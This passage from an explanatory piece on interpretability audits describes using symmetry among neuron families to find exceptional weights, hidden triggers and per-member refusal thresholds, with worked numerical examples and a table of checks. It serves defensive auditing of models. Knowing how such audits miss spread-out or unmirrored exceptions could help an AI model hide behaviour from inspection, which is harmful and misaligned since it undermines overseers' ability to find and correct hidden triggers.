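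The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers such guarantees unworkable for large networks in the long run. In its example, an early curve detector excites a later one, but to prove anything about the later neuron, a researcher would have to rule out an "anti-early curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the effect. ARC proposes to assume that no such neuron exists unless someone points it out, and to revise the conclusion if someone does. This is reasonable for noise but riskier for exceptions, because an exception is structure that nobody has pointed out yet. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure would make the conclusions robust, so the approach's value to an auditor depends on that search.

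Noise also makes it harder to find an exception that is spread over many weights. Suppose one neuron has 1,000 incoming weights with the same noise as before, and each is also 0.2 too high. No single weight stands out. The sum of the neuron's squared residuals, which worked in the example without noise, no longer helps, because noise alone makes it about 1,000 and typically varies it by 45, while the exception adds only 40. The plain sum of the residuals reveals the exception, which adds 200, while noise typically moves the sum by only about 32.

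This works because all the shifts go in the same direction. If half of the weights were 0.2 too high and half 0.2 too low, the shifts would cancel in the plain sum. An input that activates mainly the raised connections could still push the neuron's total up by as much as 100. The auditor would have to guess which connections to add and which to subtract, and there are far too many combinations to try. So a spread-out exception may be easier to find from the neuron's behaviour than from its weights, if the auditor has the right inputs.

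Assuming the wrong symmetry group can do more damage to an audit than noise. In the earlier example of ten curve detectors that feed ten others, suppose the weight is 1 when the later detector is rotated 36 degrees forward from the earlier one and 0 when it is rotated 36 degrees back, except that one of the weights that should be 0 is 0.3. The table shows the residuals under the correct assumption and under the mistaken assumption that mirror images also behave alike, which puts all 20 weights into one set.

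| Weights | Residual, rotation only | Residual, rotation and reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten weights of 1 | 0 | 0.485 |
| Nine weights of 0 | −0.03 | −0.515 |
| The exception, 0.3 | 0.27 | −0.215 |

The exception would have the largest residual under the correct group but has the smallest under the wrong one, so an auditor using the wrong group and working down a ranked list would reach it last. With the wrong group, the other residuals cluster around two values instead of around zero, which suggests that the set combines two kinds of weight. An auditor who is unsure about a symmetry can leave it out of the group. This leaves more values to interpret but avoids averaging weights that ought to differ.

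Finally, the exception may come from outside the family. Suppose a neuron that belongs to no family excites curve 3 with a weight of 2 and has no connection to the other nine detectors. The weights between the two families can still be perfectly symmetric, with a residual of zero. To catch the outside connection, the auditor can treat the outside neuron as invariant and expect equal weights to all ten detectors. The average is then 0.2, and the connection to curve 3 has a residual of 1.8. This will also raise false alarms, because an outside neuron may legitimately connect more strongly to the detector for one orientation.

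Examining the geometry of the representations cannot replace any of this, because the months' representations still formed a circle after researchers deleted the statistics that directly linked the months.

### Which checks have to cover every member

To extend a conclusion from one member of a family to the rest, an auditor can calculate the margin once for the whole idealised family, as in the permutation proofs. But the real members depart from the ideal by different amounts, and the auditor has to measure each departure because it can't be inferred from another member. Likewise, the auditor can check the shared pattern on one member but has to check anything that could differ between members on all of them.

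| Check | Members to cover |
|---|---|
| Explaining what the shared pattern of weights computes | One, with a second to catch mistakes |
| Establishing by intervention what the pattern does to later layers | One, with a second to catch mistakes |
| Working out the margin of the idealised family | One |
| Confirming that each neuron belongs to the family and has the right place in the order | Every member |
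| Comparing incoming weights, outgoing weights and thresholds with the pattern | Every member, including connections to outside neurons |
| Running transformed versions of the same test inputs | Every member |
| Checking the point at which the model acts, such as the score at which it refuses | Every member |
| Looking for inputs that activate one member but have no counterpart for the others | Every member |

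In the first two rows, a second member is worth checking because an error in explaining the pattern would affect the whole family. This second member should be as different from the first as possible. For refusal, that would mean a language with little training data rather than a close relative of English.

Most checks on every member need little human time. With 100 test inputs and 1,000 members, a computer has to run the network 100,000 times and report the results for each member separately. The test set should include typical inputs as well as odd ones, like the string @@ that disrupted Claude's line counting.

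The last row of the table needs a different method. If the auditor designs all the tests for one member and then transforms them for the others, the tests can miss a trigger that has no counterpart for the first member. To look for one, the auditor can collect the real inputs that activate each member most strongly, transform them to suit the first member, and flag any that fail to activate it. For curve detectors, this only requires rotating images. For text, the auditor would need a translation or substitution that preserves the meaning, and a faulty one would look like an exception.

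The auditor needs to study flagged members separately. If there are only a few, the auditor can remove them from the family and keep the shortcut for the rest, as engineers do in model checking when one program breaks the rules. If the checks flag a large part of the family, the auditor should stop carrying conclusions over, because the supposed pattern doesn't describe the network. The shortcut never covered neurons that belong to no family, so the auditor has to examine them another way.
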